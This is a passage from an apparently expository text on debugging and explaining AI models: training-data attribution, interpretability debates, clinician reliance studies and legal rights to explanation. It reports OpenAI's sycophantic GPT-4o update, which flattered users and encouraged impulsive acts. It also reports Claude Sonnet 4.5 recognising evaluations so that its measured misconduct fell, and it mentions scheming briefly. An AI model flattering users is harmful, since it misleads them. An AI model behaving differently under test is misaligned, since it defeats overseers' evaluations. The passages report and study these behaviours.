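Influence functions require a lot of computation for large language models, and their results can be unstable when training has several stages. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to name the likely source of its responses. It gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and response, and the other adds a special marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. A developer can later put the marker before a prompt to get the response followed by the tag of its likely source.

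The researchers tried this on two eight-billion-parameter models and five training datasets. The tags were correct about 96% of the time on new examples. However, a separate one-billion-parameter classifier was correct about 98% of the time when it sorted the responses of models trained without tags. High accuracy therefore doesn't require access to how a response was produced. A tag may only indicate which dataset the text most resembles, which need not be the one that caused the behaviour.

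The researchers also converted two of the datasets to multiple choice, so that each response was a single letter. The tagged models still identified the right source most of the time, while the accuracy of the outside methods sometimes fell to nearly zero. This shows that the tags don't depend only on the style of a response, but the models could still have identified the source from the question.

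A tag for a whole dataset is useful when the developer can remove or reweight that dataset. It would have been less useful for the Russian replies if the malformed pairs had been a small part of a large, mostly sound dataset, because the developer would still have had to search the dataset for the problem.

Engineers can also infer the cause of a fault from the pattern of errors. Shbita and colleagues studied a model from IBM's Granite family that was poor at filling in missing code. Its code was mostly correct but often wrongly indented. The training examples divided programs only at logical boundaries, so the missing middle part rarely began with an indent, and the model had never learned to produce one.

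The team found the fault without examining the model's activations. They rebuilt the data by splitting programs at random points, then fine-tuned again. The share of gaps that the model filled correctly at the first attempt rose from 0.15 to 0.72 for single-line gaps and from 0.06 to 0.45 for gaps of several lines. Better indentation may not account for the whole gain, because the earlier figures are for the finished version of the model and the later ones are for a fine-tuned base version.

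Shbita and colleagues also test whether missing data is the problem by adding the test questions to the training set and checking whether the model can learn them. Another Granite model scored about 20% at writing database queries in GraphQL, and a better prompt raised this only to 27%. With the test questions in its training data, it scored 96%. The model had seen the answers, so this score doesn't measure its skill, but it does show that the model could learn to write such queries. Training on 10,000 separate examples then raised accuracy to 50%, and mixing those examples into a much larger general dataset raised it to 60%.

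### OpenAI's account of a flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

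In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account, it added that the update had used clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an extra reward signal. Combined with changes to memory and fresher data, this may have made the model more sycophantic. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the longer account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

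The explanation is plausible, since people tend to click thumbs-up on answers that please them. But it involves several changes made together, and OpenAI presented it as a likely contribution, not a proven cause. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time would separate their effects, but it would be expensive. OpenAI could end the immediate harm without knowing the exact cause because it still had the previous version. Reverting to an earlier version is less useful when a fault has been present for several versions, or when the update also fixed something important.

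Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that good interpretability tools might have helped the company trace this vague impression to specific changes in behaviour and their causes. Goodfire develops such tools, so it has an interest in the claim. A simpler response would have been to measure what the testers had noticed, for example by sampling the old and new models on the same 200 prompts and counting how often each endorsed a bad idea.

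### What debugging requires

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand to debug it. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it now works on specific problems, measures progress on tasks with a checkable result, and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, before trying anything more complicated.

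The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misconduct in Anthropic's existing behavioural tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a partial understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better than this simple method.

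The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, though it recommends building a targeted dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding a model's mechanism. He compares the choice of aim to a choice between two ways of debugging software. A programmer can print a few values, run the program and guess again, perhaps many times, or use a debugger to stop the program at the point of failure and inspect everything. Gao thinks full understanding would be most valuable when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example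 when a model might be scheming (behaving well to hide other aims).

Critics of this position reply that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't fully solve the problem, because structure elsewhere in the network could invalidate the answer. Networks also compensate for damage to some extent. When researchers disable one component, others may take over its function, so the experiment understates the component's importance. Gao points to progress in finding circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. The circuits found are increasingly simple and pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

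The pragmatic view fits the evidence better for the faults in this section that engineers diagnosed. They exposed Gemma's mistake by renaming two parameters and explained the bad indentation by inspecting the training data. Gao's argument concerns faults for which no edit gives a clear answer. If a model responds to a prompt as a likely test, it may respond to the edited prompt the same way, so further sampling might not help the engineer find the cause.

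An experiment could settle part of this disagreement. The DeepMind team wants ambitious work to be judged on practical tasks, like any other method. One possible explanation Karvonen and colleagues give for their negative result is that activations alone don't contain the causal connection, so recovering it requires access to circuits or parameters. If so, a tool based on circuits should do better on the same 1,294 claims than the predictor that reads only the conversation.

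## Getting domain experts to use a model well

An engineer who doubts a model's output can edit the input and run the model again, but a radiologist usually has only the output and her own reading of the image. If the two disagree, she has to decide which to believe, and an opaque model gives her little help.

Suppose a radiologist and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. In another 16% of cases only she is right, and in the remaining 16% only the model is, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If she disagreed with a colleague, she could ask what he had seen. He might point out a shadow behind a rib that she had missed, or an old scar that she knows is harmless, and either answer could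 settle the question.

Some clinicians want explanations mainly when they disagree with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one participant would open the explanation if the model's risk estimate conflicted with their own impression of the patient, but probably not if the two matched.

### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists at a large American teaching hospital handled such disagreements. Over ten months from January 2019, they studied 40 radiologists in three departments and observed more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had a neural-network tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its outputs. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the tool's output.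 In each department, the two differed in most observed cases.

| Department | What the tool showed | How radiologists could check it | What they usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible nodules on a CT scan | Scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast, compare earlier scans | Inspected each circle, then accepted or rejected it |
| Breast (cancer) | Shapes around suspected cancers on a mammogram | Zoom in and compare earlier images, with less than three minutes per patient | Dismissed the result after a brief look |
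| Paediatrics (bone age) | An age in years and months | Look again at one hand X-ray and a textbook with one picture per year of age | Kept their first opinion |

Only the chest radiologists regularly used the tool's results. One of them was puzzled by three circles in places he hadn't marked. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. A colleague called the tool "mission-critical".

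The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day. Their tool often flagged scars and other harmless tissue that they had already considered, and one of them called checking it "just another step for me to do". The paediatric radiologists had welcomed their tool, but they didn't know how to interpret an answer like "11 years 8 months" when their own method worked in whole years. They wondered whether the tool based its answer on the fingers or the wrist, and had no way to find out.

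Since all three tools were similarly opaque, opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on how much a tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. The chest radiologists worried about missing nodules among hundreds of similar white spots, so they wanted a second search. They never learned why the tool had circled a spot, but they could check whether it was a nodule, which partly made up for not knowing.

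The evidence comes from one hospital, and its departments differed in many ways. The study didn't measure whether patients did better, and the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that raised so many false alarms. But the study counts against the view of the hospital's AI research leader, who thought users would accept unexplained results if a tool performed well. In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with paediatric radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, yet the radiologists at this hospital rarely changed their minds because of it.

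### What experts ask for

Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (University of Edinburgh, 2024), describes experts who either rely too much on AI systems or refuse to use them. Her review of earlier research found that new systems often disrupt experts' work and make it harder for them to apply their expertise. Explanations don't necessarily fix this, because experts reject many of them as too technical or irrelevant to the task, and others encourage overreliance.

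Part of the difficulty is that developers and domain experts have different ideas of what information is useful. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance scores.

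Needs also differ between specialists. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, suggests that an endoscopist may need the location of a lesion and the features that favour competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need evidence that can be traced in the tissue. Doctors may also think about lawsuits. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) examines how they connect possible errors with legal risk, and notes that ordering extra tests or referring a patient can offer some protection. A doctor who overrules a model may therefore want a record of the evidence for her own decision as well as an explanation of the model's.

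Patients may want yet another kind of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report on a study of clinical scenarios, reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which would tell the refused loan applicant what to change.

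Giving people the explanation they prefer can make them more willing to accept a model's advice, though this is only good if the advice is right. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after seeing a model's advice. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values.

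### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. As trust rises, appropriate reliance can stay the same or get worse. Suppose doctors use a model on 100 yes-or-no cases, and it is right in 80 and wrong in 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
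| Right advice followed | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total agreement with the model | 82 | 94 |
| Right advice overruled | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

Doctors decide correctly when they follow right advice or overrule wrong advice, so they made 78 correct decisions without explanations (70 + 8) and 78 with them (76 + 2). The explanations did not make the doctors more accurate, although a survey would probably show that they increased trust, and a vendor could truthfully say that doctors agreed with the model more often. The doctors would have got 80 decisions right by following the model every time.

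If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a the share of right advice that doctors follow, and b the share of wrong advice that they follow, then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

Here explanations raise a from 0.875 to 0.95 and b from 0.60 to 0.90. The gain on right advice equals the loss on wrong advice because p is 0.80. If the model were right 90% of the time and doctors followed it just as readily, explanations would raise their accuracy from 82.8% to 86.5%. At a hospital where the model, like the X-ray model that relied on a hospital tag, was right only half the time, explanations would lower their accuracy from 63.8% to 52.5%.

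The same explanations can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the model is wrong in the test. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. This is like testing only the 80 cases in which the model was right, where anything that makes people agree with the model more often will appear to help.

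### Explanations that make bad advice persuasive

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people and a model could do better together than either could alone. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from the American law school admission test. The study used models about as accurate as the participants, because people paired with a much better model can improve just by copying it. The teams did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

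In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 American clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the models whose predictions they saw were systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

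| Model's advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. It fell eleven points when they used the biased models, and explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. A heatmap over irrelevant parts of an X-ray might have warned them about the bias. Likewise, in the studies of planted faults, people often failed to reject a faulty model after seeing its heatmaps.

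Language models can write explanations that are easier to read than heatmaps, but that ease may make the explanations riskier. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without a model that was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of advice. The table shows how people's accuracy changed, in percentage points.

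| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text had the best overall result but did the most harm when the model was wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, it raised scores by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, text would have a higher average score than the bare prediction whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time, even though it made people worse at catching errors.

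The language model's explanations rarely included invented signs of disease. More often, they relied on vague criteria that the image only partly met. For example, one explanation for a wrong diagnosis of melanoma was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. When the advice was right, people trusted text explanations more than heatmaps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

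Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without help, the doctors listed the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and anywhere in their three answers in 16.1%. The model's suggestions raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Unlike the lay participants, the doctors improved most when they saw only the model's prediction. The researchers report that experienced doctors resisted being misled by text.

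That resistance may be real, but doctors who were right about one time in nine had little accuracy to lose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear. The doctors may even have relied on the model too little. The model was right in about 79% of their cases, but they included the right diagnosis in only about 60% after seeing its suggestions. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports a similar pattern, in which clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. This is weak evidence because the article is a news summary without figures.

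### Trials in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent benefit. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

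Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. The other two formats didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with working alone.

The list of five resembles how doctors normally consider several diagnoses, but it encouraged the most overreliance. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. *Medizinische Diagnosen*, a press release from LMU München, one of the universities involved, suggests that a list can seem to cover every possibility.

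Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a model's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice its mistakes. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came alone, so they were about equally good at rejecting bad advice either way. The reasoning probably helped largely because it led them to accept good advice more often.

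GPT-4's advice was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right about 16 of the 20 patients, compared with 15 when it didn't. The advantage of step-by-step advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It wasn't significant on the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, but that comparison leaves out some of the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The advantage over a bare diagnosis also fell short of the usual threshold for significance when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

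Heatmaps have a weaker record. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so much of the support for explanations in medical imaging comes from weaker research.

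### The argument that explanations give false assurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that doctors can't reliably use current methods to decide whether to trust a model's output for a particular patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there, and a doctor who sees a cloudy patch in that area may wrongly assume that the model used it. They recommend keeping explanations as tools for developers and auditors, and say hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead.

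CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* adds that doctors may mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease. Its example is a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and lists low blood pressure as the main contributing factor. This only means that blood pressure affected the model's estimate. A doctor could easily read it as an account of what caused the patient's illness and choose a treatment on that basis.

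One reply is that doctors need to know a model's reasons if they are to do more than approve its output. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that practitioners who understand how a model reached a recommendation can question both the model and their own judgement, and improve their practice as a result. The chest radiologists questioned results in this way without seeing the model's reasons, but they had detailed scans to consult. The paediatric radiologists had only one X-ray and a number, so an explanation might have helped them more.

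Another reply is that Ghassemi and colleagues were criticising the methods of 2021. Unlike a bright patch on a heatmap, step-by-step text can contain claims that a doctor can check, such as "the nodule has grown from 4 to 7 millimetres since the last scan". She can measure the nodule herself, and the sentence gives her relevant information about the patient even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

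This distinction could explain why text helped the radiologists but made lay people easier to mislead. The radiologists could compare the reasoning with the scan and their own knowledge, while the lay participants had no good way to judge whether a mole's uneven edge meant cancer. None of these studies tested this directly. Ghassemi also co-wrote the dermatology study, and its results for lay people support the original warning. The false-assurance argument seems right about heatmaps and about readers who can't check what they are told, but it is too broad when applied to every explanation given to a specialist.

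### Introducing a model to the people who will use it

Hospitals and banks should involve experts before choosing a model. Experts can identify which decision the model would change, which mistakes would be dangerous and which outputs they could verify. In the pneumonia project, doctors recognised why asthma appeared to lower risk, which the data alone couldn't show. Simkute also recommends training, support during the first months and continuing contact with the developers, and treats these as foundations for explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* similarly found, in a study with simulated patients, that successful use depended more on clinical performance, as judged by biomedical experts, and on users' initial attitudes than on the explanation interface.

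Experts also need to know how often the model is wrong about cases like the one in front of them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes the question of whether researchers studied "patients like mine". An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the worked X-ray example, the model is wrong for about 5% of patients overall. When it predicts "sick", it is wrong for 5 of 385 patients (1.3%) if the lesion sign is present and 20 of 115 (17%) if the sign is absent. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to look again at patients in the second group, even if she doesn't know about the hospital tag.

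The error rates shown to a doctor have to come from the hospital where she works. At a hospital where the tag appears at random, the model would be wrong for 80% of the patients it calls sick without a lesion sign. Rates from small groups are also rough estimates. Four errors in 20 similar cases is a rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The case for showing doctors such rates rests more on this arithmetic than on trials with doctors.

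It also matters when people see the model's suggestion. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people who saw it before making their own decision did worse when it was wrong. Asking doctors to commit to an opinion first is an easy precaution, but all three departments in the hospital study already did so, and two still made little use of their tools. Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists consult colleagues only when they are especially unsure, whereas the tools produced a result for every case. A breast radiologist with three minutes per patient might get more from a tool that she opens only when in doubt.

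Some researchers would instead divide the work between radiologists and models. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) presents a proposal by the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, a model could gather background from patient records before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or handle routine cases alone and pass difficult ones to a doctor. The last option avoids many disagreements between doctor and model, but nobody would overrule the model on the cases it handles alone.

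Whatever the arrangement, the hospital should measure how often doctors overrule the model when it is right and when it is wrong. For each case, it needs the doctor's first opinion, the model's output, the doctor's final decision and, once known, the correct answer. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 100 patients will include only about five errors, too few to show whether doctors catch them. A test on past cases with known outcomes can include more errors, though it shouldn't include so many that doctors become unusually suspicious. The hospital can then put the measured values of a and b into the accuracy formula with the model's real error rate.

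The gastroenterology review recommends comparing predictions alone, with explanations, and with both explanations and a statement of uncertainty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful extra check, in which researchers shuffled the reasons attached to a model's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If doctors accept advice just as often with shuffled reasons, the presence of an explanation, rather than its content, is persuading them. The hospital should then remove or redesign the explanation. If doctors instead overrule too much good advice, the hospital should find out whether they lack time, training or a way to check the output.

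## Deciding whether to deploy without an explanation

A hospital or bank may know how often a model is wrong and how its staff respond to it without knowing why the model produces its outputs. Before using the model, the organization should find out whether the law entitles anyone to an explanation. If not, it can consider whether testing could substitute for one. Many factors besides the model's opacity affect whether people then adopt it.

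### The refused phone contract

In the European Union, the main right to reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2017 that the GDPR did, while Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not.

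The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

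An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought it should disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a genuine right to an explanation, but not necessarily to everything on that list. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal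 data had been different.

That is a counterfactual explanation. The bank in the earlier example could tell its applicant which data the model used and that it would have approved her if she had owed 30% of her card limit instead of 45%. But citing her income would presumably fail the Court's test if the model had refused her because of her postcode.

Trade secrets don't automatically override the right of access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

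The judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court had already held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee follow the score. If a radiologist examines an X-ray herself and then makes the diagnosis, her patient probably can't use this right to ask how the network works.

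An applicant may learn very little even from a true counterfactual. Suppose the model would approve her at 30% of her limit but refuse her at 29%, or refuse her at 30% if she had also opened a new account. She could follow the bank's explanation almost exactly and be refused again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model unless it is stable, either around the suggested change or around the applicant's current position. The paper proposes adding a card that states how far the explanation holds. In its example, the advice remains valid as long as the applicant increases her savings enough and doesn't open a checking account. The Court did not ask for such a card, but a bank with access to its own model could produce one.

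### Article 86 after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A diagnostic X-ray network would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, which falls under Annex I, so Article 86 wouldn't apply.

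The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* lists that article under remedies, in a chapter that the postponement doesn't cover, so it seems to apply before the high-risk rules do.

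Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that make a system high-risk don't yet apply to those listed in Annex III. The amended text on starting dates doesn't reconcile the two. Until December 2027, a bank that ignores an applicant's request for an explanation may be breaking the law, though the applicant may not be able to enforce the request.

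The amended Act's rules apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. This seems to exempt a credit model that a bank adopts in 2026 and leaves unchanged, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect anyway, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. Article 86 would matter most where a loan officer really makes the decision herself, since the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies only to fully automated decisions.

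In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says these explanations should let people challenge decisions effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) casts doubt on whether explaining the algorithm is enough, since this leaves out the social setting of the decision. An applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score by 12 points may still have no answer to her complaint that the bank shouldn't use postcodes at all.

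The AI Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, again from the postponed dates. A chart of each input's contribution to the prediction may not achieve this. The paper on explanation cards describes a doctor who sees SHAP values for age of −0.22 in a 43-year-old's predicted heart-disease risk and about zero in a 53-year-old's. She might conclude that the model would give her patient a higher risk if he were older. But in one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls with age even though the SHAP values for age rise, because changing the age also changes the contributions of other inputs. Her conclusion would be valid for an additive model, in which each input's contribution depends on that input alone.

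### Refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. This applies whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on the reasons lenders must give for adverse credit decisions made with algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex models, and *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the official sample forms. In the later circular, the agency said that ticking a reason on the checklist is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision.

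The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, so a bank should no longer cite them as current guidance. But the circulars interpreted existing law, and withdrawing them didn't repeal the statute or Regulation B. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders must "disclose the actual reasons for denial". According to a passage quoted by the CDIA, a trade association for credit-reporting companies, this holds even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

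The commentary gives lenders some choice in how they pick those reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 15 points for credit use and 20 for length of employment, while people near the pass mark average 40 and 30, and all applicants average 25 and 35. Her biggest shortfall is credit use under the first method and length of employment under the second. Both answers are correct for their baselines, as were the two integrated gradients results for the hospital tag.

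The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" without saying whether she has lived at her address for too short a time or how much longer she would need to stay. An American notice can therefore meet the legal standard and still give her less practical help than the counterfactual in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

| Law | Who can ask | What they can learn | Position in October 2026 |
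|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone who considers herself harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicable on paper since August 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 |
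| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant refused credit by a person or a model | The specific principal reasons | In force, without the two withdrawn circulars |

Outside lending, people often have weaker rights to an explanation. Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI* cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a criminal case in which the court did not find that an unexplained risk assessment violated due process.

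None of the three laws in the table bans opaque models, but they require an organisation to give reasons that are true of its own model. This is much easier with a scorecard than with a neural network and a separate explanation method. For a lender, this strengthens the case for a readable model even if an opaque one is slightly more accurate.

### London's argument from medicine

If nobody is legally entitled to reasons, as may be the case for the X-ray network, the hospital can consider relying on tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine already does this with treatments, and patients have benefited because somebody checked that the treatments worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades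 although its mechanism is still uncertain.

London also argues that doctors' theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong. For example, people who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1991, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. On London's view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it can't explain the model may be making a similar mistake, by preferring a satisfying explanation to better results.

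The main objection is that conditions change more often for models than for drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly. An X-ray network depends on the scanner, the software that prepares the image and the habits of the ward, any of which can change overnight. The models that did badly at other hospitals had done well when tested at their own. Retraining also produces a new model, so the old test results may no longer apply.

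Knowing the mechanism helps people predict which changes will matter. If doctors know that the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, they expect trouble in patients with kidney failure, even if the trial included no such patients. A hospital that doesn't know what its neural network relies on can't predict in this way whether a new scanner will affect the network's performance.

London proposes limiting each system to tasks for which somebody has tested its accuracy and reliability. This works for known changes, such as using a model meant for adults on children, but can miss changes the hospital may not notice, such as new scanner software.

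London's comparison with drugs also calls for more evidence than many models have. Drug trials randomly assign patients to treatment or placebo and measure their outcomes. Tests of medical models often measure accuracy on old records, which doesn't establish whether patients do better when doctors use the model. London gives a good reason to accept an opaque model after a proper trial, but much less reason to accept one that has only a high AUC on its maker's data.

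### What a clean test record proves

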